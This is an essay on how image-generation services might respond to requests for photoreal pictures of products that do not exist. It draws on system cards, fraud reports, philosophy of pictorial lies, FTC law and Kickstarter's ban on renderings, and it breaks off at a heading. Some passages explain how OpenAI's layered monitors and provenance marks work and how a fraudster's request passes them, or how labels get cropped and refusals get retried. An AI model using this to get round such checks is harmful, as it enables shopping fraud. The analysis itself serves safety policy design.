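# How an image model should respond to requests for photoreal products that do not exist

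## The request, the possible responses, and how the pictures are used

An image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description. The best ones now make photoreal pictures, which an ordinary viewer would take for photographs. People use them to picture imaginary products, meaning products that nobody has made, whether or not anyone intends to. An industrial designer might want such a picture to show colleagues a new kettle before the company pays for tooling. A fraudster might want it for a shop page that takes orders for kettles but never ships them. Both can type the same words and get the same picture, so the company that runs the model has to decide how the model should respond without knowing which of them is making the request.

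Suppose a person, the requester, asks an image model for "a photoreal picture of a brushed steel kettle with a long curved spout and a walnut handle, on a white background." A viewer is anyone who later sees the picture without having seen the request, such as a manager in a meeting or a shopper on a phone. The requester knows that nobody makes this kettle, but a viewer has only the picture and whatever surrounds it to go on.

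### How an image service handles the request

The program that draws is only one part of an image service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out the rest. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's risks, tests and safeguards. This one covers the image models that OpenAI released in September 2026.)

A language model first checks the kettle request against OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, the model refuses it before image generation starts, which OpenAI calls an upstream refusal. A request for a steel kettle breaks no policy, so the model lets it through.

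A language model can also do a lot of work on the request itself. In April 2026 OpenAI added a "thinking mode", which according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lets the system search the web, make several images from one prompt and turn a basic prompt into a researched and planned picture. For the kettle, the system might look up how a spout joins the body and then draw the kettle from four sides. The requester wrote twenty-one words, and the system supplies most of what makes the picture convincing.

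A safety monitor, which is a separate model, then checks requests, uploaded images and finished images against policy. OpenAI trained its monitor to reason about "prompt intent and content policies". The monitor checks all input text and images and can block a request before an image is generated. This step matters most when the requester uploads an image, such as a photograph of a rival's kettle or a shop's logo. OpenAI analyses the uploaded image and the text together to catch malicious edits.

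Then the generator draws the kettle. The monitor checks the finished picture before the requester sees it, and blocks it if it breaks policy.

Finally, a provenance mark is machine-readable information, in or attached to a file, about how the file was made. OpenAI uses two, neither of which is visible to a person looking at the picture of the kettle. The first is signed metadata, a cryptographically signed provenance record that accompanies the file. The industry standard for it is C2PA. The second is an invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read. OpenAI uses Google DeepMind's SynthID for this.

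The layers described above are those of Images 2.5. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new model that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Images 2.6 probably has much the same layers, since they seem to change slowly. OpenAI built the safeguards of Images 2.0 on those of Images 1.5, and the safeguards of Images 2.5 on those of 2.0.

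The kettle passes every check, and it would also pass if a fraudster had asked for it. The checks cover the words, the uploads and the finished picture, and they run before the shop page exists. OpenAI names greater realism as the new danger of Images 2.5, but its examples are deepfakes, which are convincing false images of real people, places or events. It sorted its test prompts into categories such as sexual content, hate and politics. Shopping fraud has no category of its own and would presumably fall under nonviolent and violent wrongdoing.

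Some people use the model through products other than ChatGPT. A business that builds such a product is called an operator, and it can set instructions for the model. An operator might be a firm that sells design software or a marketplace that helps sellers write their listings. Operators often have information that the model would otherwise lack. For example, a marketplace knows that everyone who uses its listing tool is making a listing.

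There are too many of these requests for people to review by hand. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 4, reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models. Eight weeks earlier, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) put the figure at "more than 3 billion". These counts cover images of every kind, and OpenAI doesn't break out products. If we assume for illustration that one image in a thousand is a photoreal picture of an imaginary product, that is 4 million a week. Spending thirty seconds on each would take more than 800 full-time reviewers, and the picture alone might not show them how it would be used.

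### Six possible responses

The system could draw the kettle and leave the file unmarked. The designer would get what they wanted, but anyone who saw the picture later would have no mark to check.

The model could draw the same kettle and add an invisible mark, as OpenAI's system does. The picture would look the same on the designer's slide. A marketplace that checks uploads for the mark may learn that the picture came from an image model, but a shopper with a phone won't learn this from the mark unless software detects and reports it.

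A visible label would reach that shopper directly. It consists of words or a symbol, on or beside the picture, that mark it as AI-generated for human viewers. "AI-generated" in small type under the kettle would be enough. The label is a nuisance in the design meeting, where everyone already knows the picture is AI-generated, and either the designer or the fraudster can crop it off.

The system could also ask what the picture is for before generating it. Answering takes an honest requester a few seconds, but a dishonest one can lie just as quickly. Much of the traffic also comes from other companies' software, and when a program requests two hundred pictures overnight, there may be nobody available to answer.

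A less obvious option is for the system to draw most of what the requester asked for but leave out or alter the part that causes the trouble. It might leave the shop's name off a garment, or put a blank panel where the requester wanted a safety mark. It could also make a picture that was meant to pass for a phone snapshot look plainly like a studio rendering. The system ought to tell the requester about the change, because otherwise they won't know why the picture differs from what they asked for.

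The model can also refuse, in which case it won't produce the picture, though another model might. Refusing also denies the designer a picture, and refusing a harmless request is an over-refusal.

Some of these responses can be combined. A system can ask a question and then draw a picture with an invisible mark, or it can draw an altered picture with a label on it. Two people who send the same words in the same context will get the same treatment, because the system has nothing else to tell them apart by. A rule that gives the same response to everyone who sends the same request in the same context is a response policy. Choosing a response to the kettle request therefore means choosing it for everyone who sends those twenty-one words.

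### Six test requests

A rule that seems sensible for kettles can be wrong for car seats, so the six requests below serve as a small test set for any proposed rule.

1. A kettle for a design pitch. The requester asks for the steel kettle on a white background and adds that the picture is for a pitch to the company's product team.
2. The same kettle with no purpose given. The request has the same description and stops there.
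3. The kettle as a casual phone snapshot for a shop listing. The requester wants it on a cluttered kitchen counter, slightly out of focus, with a bit of flash glare, to go on a page where people can order it.
4. A robe with a real retailer's name on it. The requester wants a plush heated robe on a rack, with a well-known clothing chain's name on the label. The chain has never sold such a robe.
5. A crowdfunding picture. The requester plans to raise money from the public for a pocket-sized water purifier and wants a photograph of it in a hiker's hand. No prototype exists.
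6. A child car seat with a safety certification mark. The picture shows a seat that nobody has built, let alone tested, with the mark clearly legible on its side.

The requests for the pitch kettle and the kettle with no stated purpose should produce the same picture. A rule that treats them differently depends on one clause that anybody can type. The snapshot shows the same object, but its blur and clutter suggest that somebody photographed a real kettle with a phone. The robe picture involves a third party, the retailer, who had no say. The crowdfunding request may well come from a sincere person who intends to build the product, but viewers would be paying for something that so far exists only as a picture. With the car seat, the possible loss is more than money, since a parent who trusts the mark may put a child in whatever arrives.

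### Honest uses

A mock-up is a picture or model that shows what a product would look like, made to judge or present a design. Designers used drawings, foam and clay for this long before image models existed. In a design review, the team might compare ten handles for a kettle in an afternoon and reject nine. Photoreal pictures help the team choose between finishes such as brushed and polished steel, because that choice depends on how light falls on the surface, which a line drawing can't show.

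The pictures also serve as concept art for films and games, which need objects that suit their worlds but don't have to work, such as a kettle for a spaceship galley. Companies also use them to test advertisements before committing to a product. They show one group of people a kettle with a walnut handle and another group a kettle with a black one, and see which gets more clicks. This use is closer to deception than the other two, because the viewers are ordinary shoppers and the company may not mention that neither kettle exists yet.

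The developers market their models for product pictures. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI aims Sunburst, the slower and more precise of its two Images 2.5 models, mainly at uses such as product photos and marketing materials. One use suggested in the announcement of Images 2.6 is turning "a product shot into an eye-catching loop". Many of these pictures will show real products in better light, but a company that sells its model for product pictures can hardly treat a request for one as suspicious in itself.

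In June 2026, Amazon began showing pictures of imaginary products in its own shopping app. *Amazon uses AI to invent products you can’t buy* (Weisberger, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a customer may want a shirt with a draped collar but not know the term "cowl neck". As the customer types a description into the search bar, AI-generated pictures appear below it and change with each added word. The customer taps the closest one, and Amazon shows real items that look similar. The feature began with clothing and home goods. Weisberger is scornful and thinks a shop already full of doubtful listings was the last place that needed this. But nobody can order the pictured shirt, and tapping it leads to items that are for sale. At the top of an ordinary listing, the same picture would imply that the shirt itself was for sale. So knowing that shoppers will see a picture in a shop isn't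 enough to tell whether its use is honest.

### What the surveys and complaint counts can tell

Fraud with AI product pictures takes three forms. A seller can take the money and send nothing, or send a product worse than the one pictured. A buyer can use an image model to add damage to a photograph of a real product, then ask for a refund. Hardly any of the published figures distinguish between these forms, and several don't separate AI pictures from ordinary photographs.

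In an October 2026 shopping survey, 43% of Americans said AI-generated advertisements had duped them, according to an AFP report of November 25, 2026 that Tuoi Tre News ran as *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026). AFP doesn't name the survey, quote the question or give the number of people who answered, so there is no way to check whether "duped" meant losing money or just briefly believing that a video was real.

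CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports a lower figure from Malwarebytes, a security software company, which found that 28% of the consumers it surveyed had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the previous year. The lower figure is a little surprising because a security company has some interest in a high number, but the two surveys asked about different things, so the gap may mean nothing. A more serious problem is that both surveys rely on shoppers to know whether AI was involved. Someone who receives a bad mug after seeing a stolen photograph may blame AI, while someone fooled by a convincing AI picture may never find out. These errors run in both directions, and we don't know how large they are.

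Neither survey helps much in estimating the base rate, the share of all such requests that come from people planning fraud, which is the number that matters most for a response policy. Surveys count shoppers, and one picture can reach a great many of them. AFP describes video advertisements that drew millions of views before Black Friday. A few sellers could deceive a large part of the public, so the base rate could be tiny even if the 43% figure is exactly right.

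Citizens Advice, a British charity that runs a consumer helpline, received 17,744 complaints about clothing and footwear in 2025, up 21% from 14,620 the year before. Of these, 82% concerned online orders. The broadcaster LBC reported the rise under the headline *AI contributes to spike in fashion sales complaints to Citizens Advice*, but the charity's figures don't support that claim. The largest group of complaints, 3,222, was about faulty goods, and the next largest, 2,360, was about late or failed deliveries. One in 13, or roughly 1,400, involved a scam. The charity published no count of complaints involving AI pictures, so none can be tied to AI from these figures, though some surely involved it. Its consumer expert, Jane Parsons, said that AI makes it easier to trick people into buying items that look nothing like the pictures. That is plausible, but the charity published no figures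 to support it.

Complaint records also miss most fraud. *Millions stung by scams with online shopping the top trap*, an undated publication from the charity Citizens Advice, estimates that scammers deceived more than seven million UK adults in the previous year. Of these, 26%, or about 1.8 million people, fell for a scam while shopping online. The estimate covers all kinds of goods and doesn't measure the use of AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1,400, but the gap is so wide that most victims evidently never call the helpline.

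### When nothing arrives

Individual cases are better evidence of how the frauds work than the totals. Tia Evans told AFP that she ordered four heated robes in early October for more than $200, after repeatedly seeing the advertisement on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Soon afterwards, the shop's website went offline and the seller stopped answering messages. Another shopper paid $280 for a "smart" Christmas tree, and the website vanished after the payment, leaving a fake invoice. Others told AFP that thieves had used their card details on gambling websites.

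The fourth test request also comes from the robes. Some of the advertisements suggested that physical shops, including H&M's, stocked them. H&M told AFP that customers had been asking for the robes, and that the advertisers had falsely used its name to "promote products that are not sold by H&M."

Uplift is the part of a fraud's harm that would not have happened without this model's picture. A seller who plans to send nothing needs only a picture good enough to draw a payment, and a photograph stolen from a real shop might do, which suggests low uplift. But a reverse image search on a stolen photograph may lead the shopper to the owner's shop and the true price. If the picture shows a robe that nobody makes, there is no original shop to find and no competitor selling the robe for less. The experts AFP spoke to said AI had lowered the cost of a convincing product demonstration, but they did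 not say by how much.

Christina Inge, a digital media expert, told AFP that these sellers try out "hundreds of ad variations to find the audience for the fake". An honest company testing advertisements for a new kettle does much the same, so a long run of similar requests is weak evidence of fraud.

### When something worse arrives

Maggie McGaugh makes unboxing videos about products she has seen in AI advertisements. She buys mostly through Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform, because it refunds orders that never arrive. Her orders do arrive, but the fabric is "like a cheap costume", she told AFP, and the products are smaller and dimmer than they looked in the advertisements.

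Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* collects several such cases. Bellingcat, a non-profit that investigates with public sources, used listings, buyers' own photographs and reverse image searches. Sellers on Facebook and Amazon offered coffee mugs that appeared to be solid amethyst and rose quartz, and buyers posted pictures of the dull objects they received. A cat-shaped lamp that appeared to be stained glass cost under $23 on several sites, although even plain domed stained-glass lamps cost at least $100. Some buyers received airbrushed plastic. The guide's examples were chosen for their clarity and do not show how common the practice is.

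Bellingcat found that some sellers disclose the truth in wording that is easy to miss, which complicates any rule about labels. The mug is described as "crystal-like". The animal ornaments look round and furry in the picture, but the title calls them "two-dimensional", and a buyer on Reddit who ordered similar ones received flat acrylic discs. A seller who has disclosed this can claim that the pictures were only illustrations, which may make it harder for a buyer who relied on them to get a refund.

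Some of Bellingcat's advice to shoppers is out of date. It tells them to look for several photographs from different angles, because image generators were poor at drawing the same object twice. OpenAI now advertises Images 2.6 for keeping products consistent from one edit to the next. A listing with five matching views of a kettle used to be decent evidence that somebody owned the kettle, but it is much weaker evidence now.

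On Vinted, a marketplace for secondhand clothes, the style of a photograph can deceive buyers. *What you see is (not) what you get*, by the fact-checking non-profit Science Feedback, describes 16 accounts whose listings looked like bedroom snapshots of somebody's old clothes. The clothes closely resembled new ones that Shein and Temu sold for half the price or less; one blouse cost about five times as much on Vinted. Science Feedback concluded that the sellers were dropshipping, meaning that they kept no stock and ordered each item from a manufacturer after the buyer had paid. Some buyers wrote that their clothes had arrived with the labels cut out. The pictures also showed signs of AI. The light was oddly even, and in some supposed mirror selfies the Apple logo on the phone was the right way round, though a mirror would have flipped it. A detection tool from the company Hive flagged several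 images as well, but Science Feedback warns that such tools can flag real images and miss generated ones.

The investigators found the sixteen accounts by scrolling through Vinted's recommendations, which showed them more of the same as they went. This proves that the practice exists, but not what share of the market it makes up. The clothes were real, but they were not secondhand, and the previous owner and bedroom implied by the pictures did not exist. The case closely resembles the kettle snapshot in the third test request, and it shows that a seller can profit from the look of a casual photograph even when the product is genuine. Vinted's moderators did little about the listings that Science Feedback reported. They hid one, but it later reappeared and the item sold. Another item sold two days after the report.

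The consumer organisation Which? also found eight advertisements with AI images for a single fashion shop on Facebook and Instagram (Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping*). DW's *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster, covers realistic advertisements for gadgets that don't exist or don't do what the sellers claim. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, has ruled against several dropshipping businesses, including the clothing seller Marble Muse, the subject of ASA's *Buyer beware*.

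Misleading product pictures existed before AI. Which?'s *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* reports a survey of more than 1,000 members of the Which? panel. Of those who had ordered something online in the past year, one in six had received an item that didn't match its description or picture. The question wasn't about AI. In one of the Citizens Advice complaints, a woman named Hannah paid £35 for a jacket she had liked for a while. It came in a different material and colour, with plastic buttons instead of the metal ones in the photograph, and the seller wanted her to post it back to China at her own expense. If she had liked the jacket for a while, it was probably a real one, and the seller may have copied a real photograph.

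### When the buyer fakes the damage

In the last kind of fraud, the buyer cheats the seller. Many Chinese shopping platforms let customers get a refund without returning the goods, which saves postage on cheap or perishable items. The customer sends a photograph of the defect, and software often approves the claim. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who deal with such claims. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, including one person who had worked for both.

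The interviewees described buyers who used AI to edit photos so that they showed mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and a clean break through a plastic phone case. One merchant had seen a buyer use a single doctored photo to claim from four shops at once. Merchants look for physically implausible details, such as suspiciously regular cracks in an eggshell, or ask for a video from several angles, which most customers decline to make. Merchants often give up because proving the fraud would cost more than the goods are worth. One platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan, about three dollars, are mostly approved right away.

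Interviews like these can show how a fraud works, step by step, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had already handled refund fraud, so their sample can't be used to estimate a rate. Some buyers in the study also committed the fraud without an image model, by tearing holes in the clothes or breaking the mirror themselves.

Refund fraud is a borderline case for this subject because the product exists and only the damage is invented. A buyer who has a real durian uploads a photograph of it and asks the model to add mould. The photograph and the instruction to spoil the product give a safety monitor evidence that the kettle request doesn't provide. However, a shop preparing a training guide for its returns desk might upload the same photograph and ask for the same edit.

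## When a picture of an imaginary product deceives

Whether a picture of an imaginary product deceives anyone depends largely on how people use it after the model makes it. The edited photograph of a mouldy durian deceives a merchant when someone submits it with a refund claim, but not the readers of a training guide whose caption explains the edit. The same applies to the kettle picture. There is a serious argument, though, that whoever makes a photoreal picture shares the blame for how it is later used.

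### Depicting a kettle and asserting that it exists

Depicting a kettle is different from telling somebody that such a kettle exists. The two are easy to confuse because people often do both at once.

Mitchell (1994), in *How to Do Things with Pictures*, borrows an example from the philosopher John G. Bennett. A traveller sees a postcard of a sunny beach and a large modern hotel, labelled "Diddle Beach". The real Diddle Beach turns out to be sharp rocks, and the biggest building for miles is a run-down gas station. The picture alone would not have misled the traveller, because it could have shown any beach, and neither would the name alone. Together they work like a false sentence, with the name as its subject and the picture as the description.

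On a shop page, the product name, the price and the order button serve the same purpose as the words "Diddle Beach". A seller who puts them around a picture of a kettle tells shoppers that the kettle is for sale and looks like this. A designer who puts the same picture on a slide headed "Proposal for next autumn" tells colleagues only what the kettle would look like if the company made it. Mitchell also allows for captions that present a constructed picture as a prediction, for example of how a finished building will look.

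Several prominent accounts of lying require the liar to use words, so on those accounts the seller has misled shoppers without lying to them. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn disagrees in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019). His example is a front page from August 1997, on which The Mirror, a British newspaper, printed a photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed, edited so that they appeared about to kiss. In the unedited photograph Fayed was facing a different way. Viebahn asks whether the publisher could truthfully deny having made the claim. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work late" can say afterwards that they never claimed they weren't coming. The Mirror could not make a similar denial, because it had committed itself to the claim by printing the picture. Ordinary speakers seem to agree. *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn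 and Wiegmann, 2023) reports an experiment with 623 participants, whose use of the word "lie" extended to pictures.

By Viebahn's test, a seller who knowingly lists an imaginary kettle as an ordinary product is lying, even if the words "we have this kettle" appear nowhere on the page. The designer isn't lying, because they never claimed the kettle was real.

### What the model tells the requester

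The requester made the kettle up, so the model can hardly deceive the requester about whether it exists. A distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) helps to explain why. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude. It was written for the company's general-access Claude models, and the artifacts it gives as examples are essays, code and summaries, so applying it to an image model is an analogy.

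Claude's honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. An assertion is performative when both speakers know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude can argue for a position it doesn't hold without lying, because the user knows what kind of text they asked for.

The kettle picture resembles the essay because the requester asked for a picture of something that doesn't exist and knows that is what they received. The service could still deceive the requester by claiming to have found the picture in a manufacturer's catalogue, or by leaving the retailer's name off the robe and presenting the result as exactly what the requester ordered.

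A shopper who later sees the picture of the kettle was not part of the exchange that produced it. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's honesty principles cover Claude's own assertions, while its harm-avoidance principles and broader values determine whether it should help a user with a task that involves deceiving someone. It may be fine for Claude to compile a report on manipulation tactics, but not to help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

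How Claude should respond depends on whether drawing an imaginary kettle is itself a lie or only possible help with somebody else's. Under the honesty principles, Claude never tries to create a false impression in the user's mind, so if the drawing were a lie, the model would have to refuse the designer as well as the fraudster. Under harm avoidance, Claude weighs the possible harm against the benefits, considering how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether it would have happened anyway. The benefit to the designer then counts in favour of drawing the kettle.

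But Askell and colleagues also say that they don't want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts or help people who are trying to deceive. The analogy with the essay is also imperfect, because a stranger who comes across a persuasive essay can usually see that somebody is arguing for something, but may mistake a photoreal picture of an imaginary kettle for a photo of a real one.

### The argument against the maker

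That weak spot is the starting point for an argument that the maker of a photoreal picture shares in any deception that follows. It runs like this:

- Viewers treat a photograph as a trace of something that was really in front of a camera.
- A photoreal picture looks like a photograph, so viewers give it the same trust.
- Whoever makes the picture knows this.
- Anyone who knowingly makes something that invites misplaced trust shares in the deception when someone is taken in.

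The idea of a trace owes a lot to the philosopher Kendall Walton, though the conclusion about makers is not his, because *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) was about real photographs and was written long before image models. Walton held that photographs are "transparent", meaning that someone who looks at an old snapshot of a dead relative literally sees the relative. His main reason was that a photograph depends on the scene without depending on anyone's beliefs about it. If your great-grandmother had smiled, the photograph would show a smile whatever the photographer thought, whereas a painting would show one only if the painter believed she had smiled or chose to add it.

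Few philosophers have accepted Walton's claim that we literally see the dead in photographs. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, reply that seeing something, even in a mirror, depends on a process that carries information about where the thing is in relation to the viewer. A photograph doesn't carry this information, because if you walk around the house with it, your position relative to its subject changes but the picture stays the same. Even so, they think photographs are good evidence of how things look. In their account, a viewer recognises a picture as a photograph and believes, usually without thinking about it, that photographs as a class carry reliable visual information. The argument against the maker needs only this belief, not Walton's claim. But Cohen and Meskin add that the belief depends on how people have used photographs in the past, and that it could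 have been different.

Shoppers' trust in product pictures has probably weakened by 2026 without disappearing. Some clearly still trust them, including the woman who spent $200 on four heated robes. Many others have heard about AI advertisements, and some have read guides to spotting them. The surveys of AI shopping scams don't measure this trust, because they counted people who said they had fallen for something. A fraudster needs little trust to make money. If an advertisement gets a million views and one viewer in ten thousand buys a robe at the price the woman paid, that is 100 sales and more than $5,000.

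Shoppers also trust that a product exists partly because it is offered for sale. If the seller replaced the photoreal kettle with a pencil sketch but kept the price and the order button, most shoppers would still expect a kettle to arrive. The photoreal picture adds apparent evidence that somebody has already made one, and it leads shoppers to expect the kettle to match the picture in detail.

A photoreal picture gets the same trust as a photograph only from viewers who take it for one. Mitchell describes how two girls in 1917 photographed cut-out fairies held up with hatpins, and how Arthur Conan Doyle, who already believed in fairies, welcomed the result as confirmation. Mitchell argues that once viewers accept a fake as a photograph, they believe its subject is real because they presume that photographs show real things. A product team that knows the picture of the kettle came from an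 image model doesn't presume this. *Photographic Manipulation and Photographic Deception* (Batori, 2018) likewise distinguishes manipulating a photograph from deceiving people with it, since a manipulated picture need not leave anyone with a false belief.

A generated picture has more than one maker, and they know different things. The requester usually knows where the picture will appear. The company that runs the model knows that some of its pictures will mislead people, but not which ones.

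The weakest step in the argument is from knowing that some pictures will deceive to sharing in the deception. Askell and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that the other person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A company that foresees some misuse of its kettle pictures isn't attempting to create such beliefs. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends. They consider the locksmith who breaks in more culpable, but they don't call the teacher blameless. The argument does show that a photoreal picture carries a risk that a sketch doesn't, and that a developer can't claim to be surprised by it. How much responsibility the developer bears depends on how often the harm happens and how bad it is, which is a matter for the response policy.

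### The shaving cream and the fake sandpaper

Courts dealt with convincing pictures of things that weren't there long before anyone could generate them. *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Warren, 1965) is the US Supreme Court's ruling on three television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. An announcer said the cream was going straight onto "tough, dry sandpaper", and a razor then shaved the surface clean in one stroke. The surface was actually plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper of that kind, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. The advertisers had a practical reason for the prop, since real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on the television sets of the day.

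By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate had stopped contesting the false soaking time. The remaining question was whether the company could show viewers a mock-up without telling them, even if the cream worked exactly as shown and the company had honestly tested it. Colgate said it could, because buyers care whether a product performs as it did on television, not how the advertiser conveyed the message.

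The Court ruled against Colgate. Warren accepted that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that somebody had done an experiment to prove it, and that viewers were now watching that experiment. The third claim was false even if the first two were true. It was also material, because the demonstration's appeal was that viewers no longer had to take the seller's word. Warren compared it to inventing a testimonial, or to saying falsely that somebody had certified the product. The comparison fits the safety mark on the child car seat in the sixth test request fairly well.

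The ruling still allowed most props. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that brought the case, first issued an order so broad that it seemed to ban every undisclosed prop in television advertising. A lower court objected, the agency narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court upheld the narrower version. Under it, an advertiser may film happy actors eating mashed potato in place of ice cream, as long as the commercial doesn't show viewers the potato while inviting them to judge the ice cream's rich texture for themselves.

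An advertiser who photographs mashed potato as ice cream is still selling ice cream that shoppers can buy. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a real kettle could probably advertise it with an accurate generated picture. The reasoning doesn't apply to someone selling a kettle that nobody makes.

The case also bears on the argument against the maker, because the FTC's complaint and order covered both Colgate and Ted Bates, the advertising agency that prepared the commercials. So the people who make a deceptive picture can be held responsible along with the seller. But Bates knew exactly what the commercials were for. A model that receives the snapshot request, which mentions the shop listing, is a little like the agency, while one that receives the bare kettle request is more like whoever supplied the plexiglass. The case doesn't decide how the law would treat either model.

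### The American test for deceptive advertising

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress, treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. The FTC (2016) used the same test in a later policy statement on advertising.

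The FTC judges the overall impression that an advertisement makes, so accurate small print may not make up for a misleading picture. Writing "crystal-like" in the description may therefore not protect the sellers whose mug looked like solid amethyst. If reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. But a seller isn't liable for every misunderstanding. The agency's example is the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

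The agency's three-part test does not include intent. The agency asks what a reasonable consumer would probably believe, whereas Askell and colleagues define deception by what the speaker is attempting. A sincere person can therefore fail the American test, and this happens easily in crowdfunding, where many people have not built anything yet but fully intend to.

### Kickstarter's ban on renderings

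Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, lets people raise money from the public for things that don't exist yet. In a September 2012 post titled *Kickstarter Is Not a Store*, the site banned product renderings from its hardware and product design projects. Pictures of a product had to be photographs of the prototype in its current state. Creators also couldn't simulate what a product might do one day.

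Kickstarter worried that backers felt as if they were shopping, that new products were especially "seductive" to them, and that they would expect too much if creators overpromised. Digital Trends, a technology site, said Kickstarter's new rules targeted renderings that might trick backers into thinking a project was further along than it was. The LIFX light bulb was one such case. Techdirt's *New Kickstarter Rules Make Sense In Principle, But Raise Big Questions* (2012) reports that the journalist Felix Salmon had pointed out that the bulb's prototype was a very long way from the polished mock-up shown throughout the project's page.

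A few days later Kickstarter explained what it meant by a rendering. SolidSmack, a product design site, reported that sketches, technical drawings and computer-aided designs were still welcome. The ban covered photorealistic renderings that backers could mistake for finished products, and it applied only to projects developing new products. Kickstarter exempted a giant rideable walking robot called Stompy because no backer expected to receive one. So the rule depended on what backers thought they would receive, regardless of whether the creator meant well.

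Kickstarter's ban on renderings annoyed designers. Core77, a site for industrial designers, recalled that the LunaTik project had used a rendering and raised $942,578 against a target of $15,000. Its readers pointed out that a good rendering can look more like the final product than a rough prototype does, and one of them suggested that Kickstarter require clear labels on renderings instead of banning them. But a photograph of an ugly prototype is much better evidence that somebody has built something, and a backer deciding whether to pay probably needs that evidence more than an accurate picture of the finished product.

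When asked in 2012 how it would recognise a rendering, Kickstarter replied, "We may not know." It gave projects only a quick review and said it would cancel a project if it learned of a rendering after launch. Making a convincing rendering took skill then, and reviewers could look at the whole project page, whereas an image model usually has only the request.

Kickstarter's *What are the rules for hardware and product design projects?* still bans photorealistic renderings and requires working prototypes. Its page on AI, *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, requires creators who use generative AI to say so on their project page and explain how they used it. Disclosure alone is not enough for design and technology projects, which must also include a video of a real prototype and can't substitute AI-generated pictures or video for it.

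### Three of the test requests

The kettle for the design pitch is the easy case because the product team knows it is a proposal, so the picture won't mislead them into thinking it exists. The designer could still deceive the team by calling it a photograph of a working sample. A milder version of Kickstarter's worry also applies, since a manager may see a finished-looking kettle and assume that somebody has checked whether the spout pours. A sentence on the slide saying the design is untested would fix that.

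The snapshot for the shop listing is much worse. The blur and flash glare don't show off the design and may even hide it. On a sales page they serve mainly as evidence that the kettle is real, which makes them equivalent to the sand on the plexiglass. A reasonable shopper would believe that evidence, and few facts, if any, are more material than whether the product exists. Small print saying that images are illustrative probably wouldn't help.

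A more innocent seller might have real kettles that match the description but no time to photograph one, and the model can't rule this out from the request. The shopper would then get the right kettle, but the seller would still have offered a made-up photograph as proof, much as Colgate did in the hypothetical where its test was honest. If the photograph helped to sell the kettle, it would seem to be deceptive too under the reasoning in the Rapid Shave case, though the shopper loses far less.

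However honest the requester's plans are, backers who see the crowdfunding picture of the water purifier in a hiker's hand will reasonably think that one exists, and many would want to know before paying that it doesn't. By the standard the FTC uses to protect shoppers, the picture is deceptive. Kickstarter wouldn't allow it at all. On a site with looser rules, the requester could put "Concept image, no prototype yet" in plain view beside the picture, which would correct most of the false belief. Backers might still assume that such a small device can make water safe to drink, which no picture can show.

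### One picture, moved

Suppose the pitch goes well, and a colleague in marketing copies the white-background kettle from the slide to the company's shop page, with a price of $90 and an order button. Shoppers would take the same picture that showed what the company might make as showing what they will get for their $90.

Whether a shop listing with a generated picture of a kettle is deceptive depends on facts that aren't in the picture. If the company has no kettles and doesn't plan to make any, the listing is a lie. If the page says clearly that the picture shows a design, that customers are ordering in advance and that the kettle will ship in June, the listing may be honest. If the factory already makes kettles that look just like the picture, the listing is an ordinary advertisement. A stranger could also commit fraud by copying the picture from the company's page to a fake shop, without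 making a new request to an image model.

The model drew the kettle once, for a meeting, and even a perfect judgement of that request would not have covered the picture's later use on the shop page. The heading "Proposal for next autumn" stayed on the slide. AI-labelling laws try, among other things, to keep that sort of information with a picture when people reuse it.

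## Choosing one response for everyone who sends the same request

An image model has to respond to the kettle request before anyone puts the picture on a slide or a shop page. If a thousand people send the request in the same context, the model cannot tell the designers from the fraudsters, so its choice of response is a policy for all of them.

Askell and colleagues recommend this approach in Claude's constitution because so many people write to Claude that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices." They imagine 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt somebody, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is useful and easy to find, so it's probably fine for Claude to tell people which chemicals not to mix, and why.

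A response policy can be a set of reasons instead of a short written rule. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company mostly gives Claude reasons instead of rules, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. But a model that reasons carefully about the kettle request still has no grounds for treating one sender differently from another. It might refuse one kettle request in ten by chance, but that wouldn't help, because a fraudster who gets a refusal can send the request again.

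### Drawing the kettle or refusing

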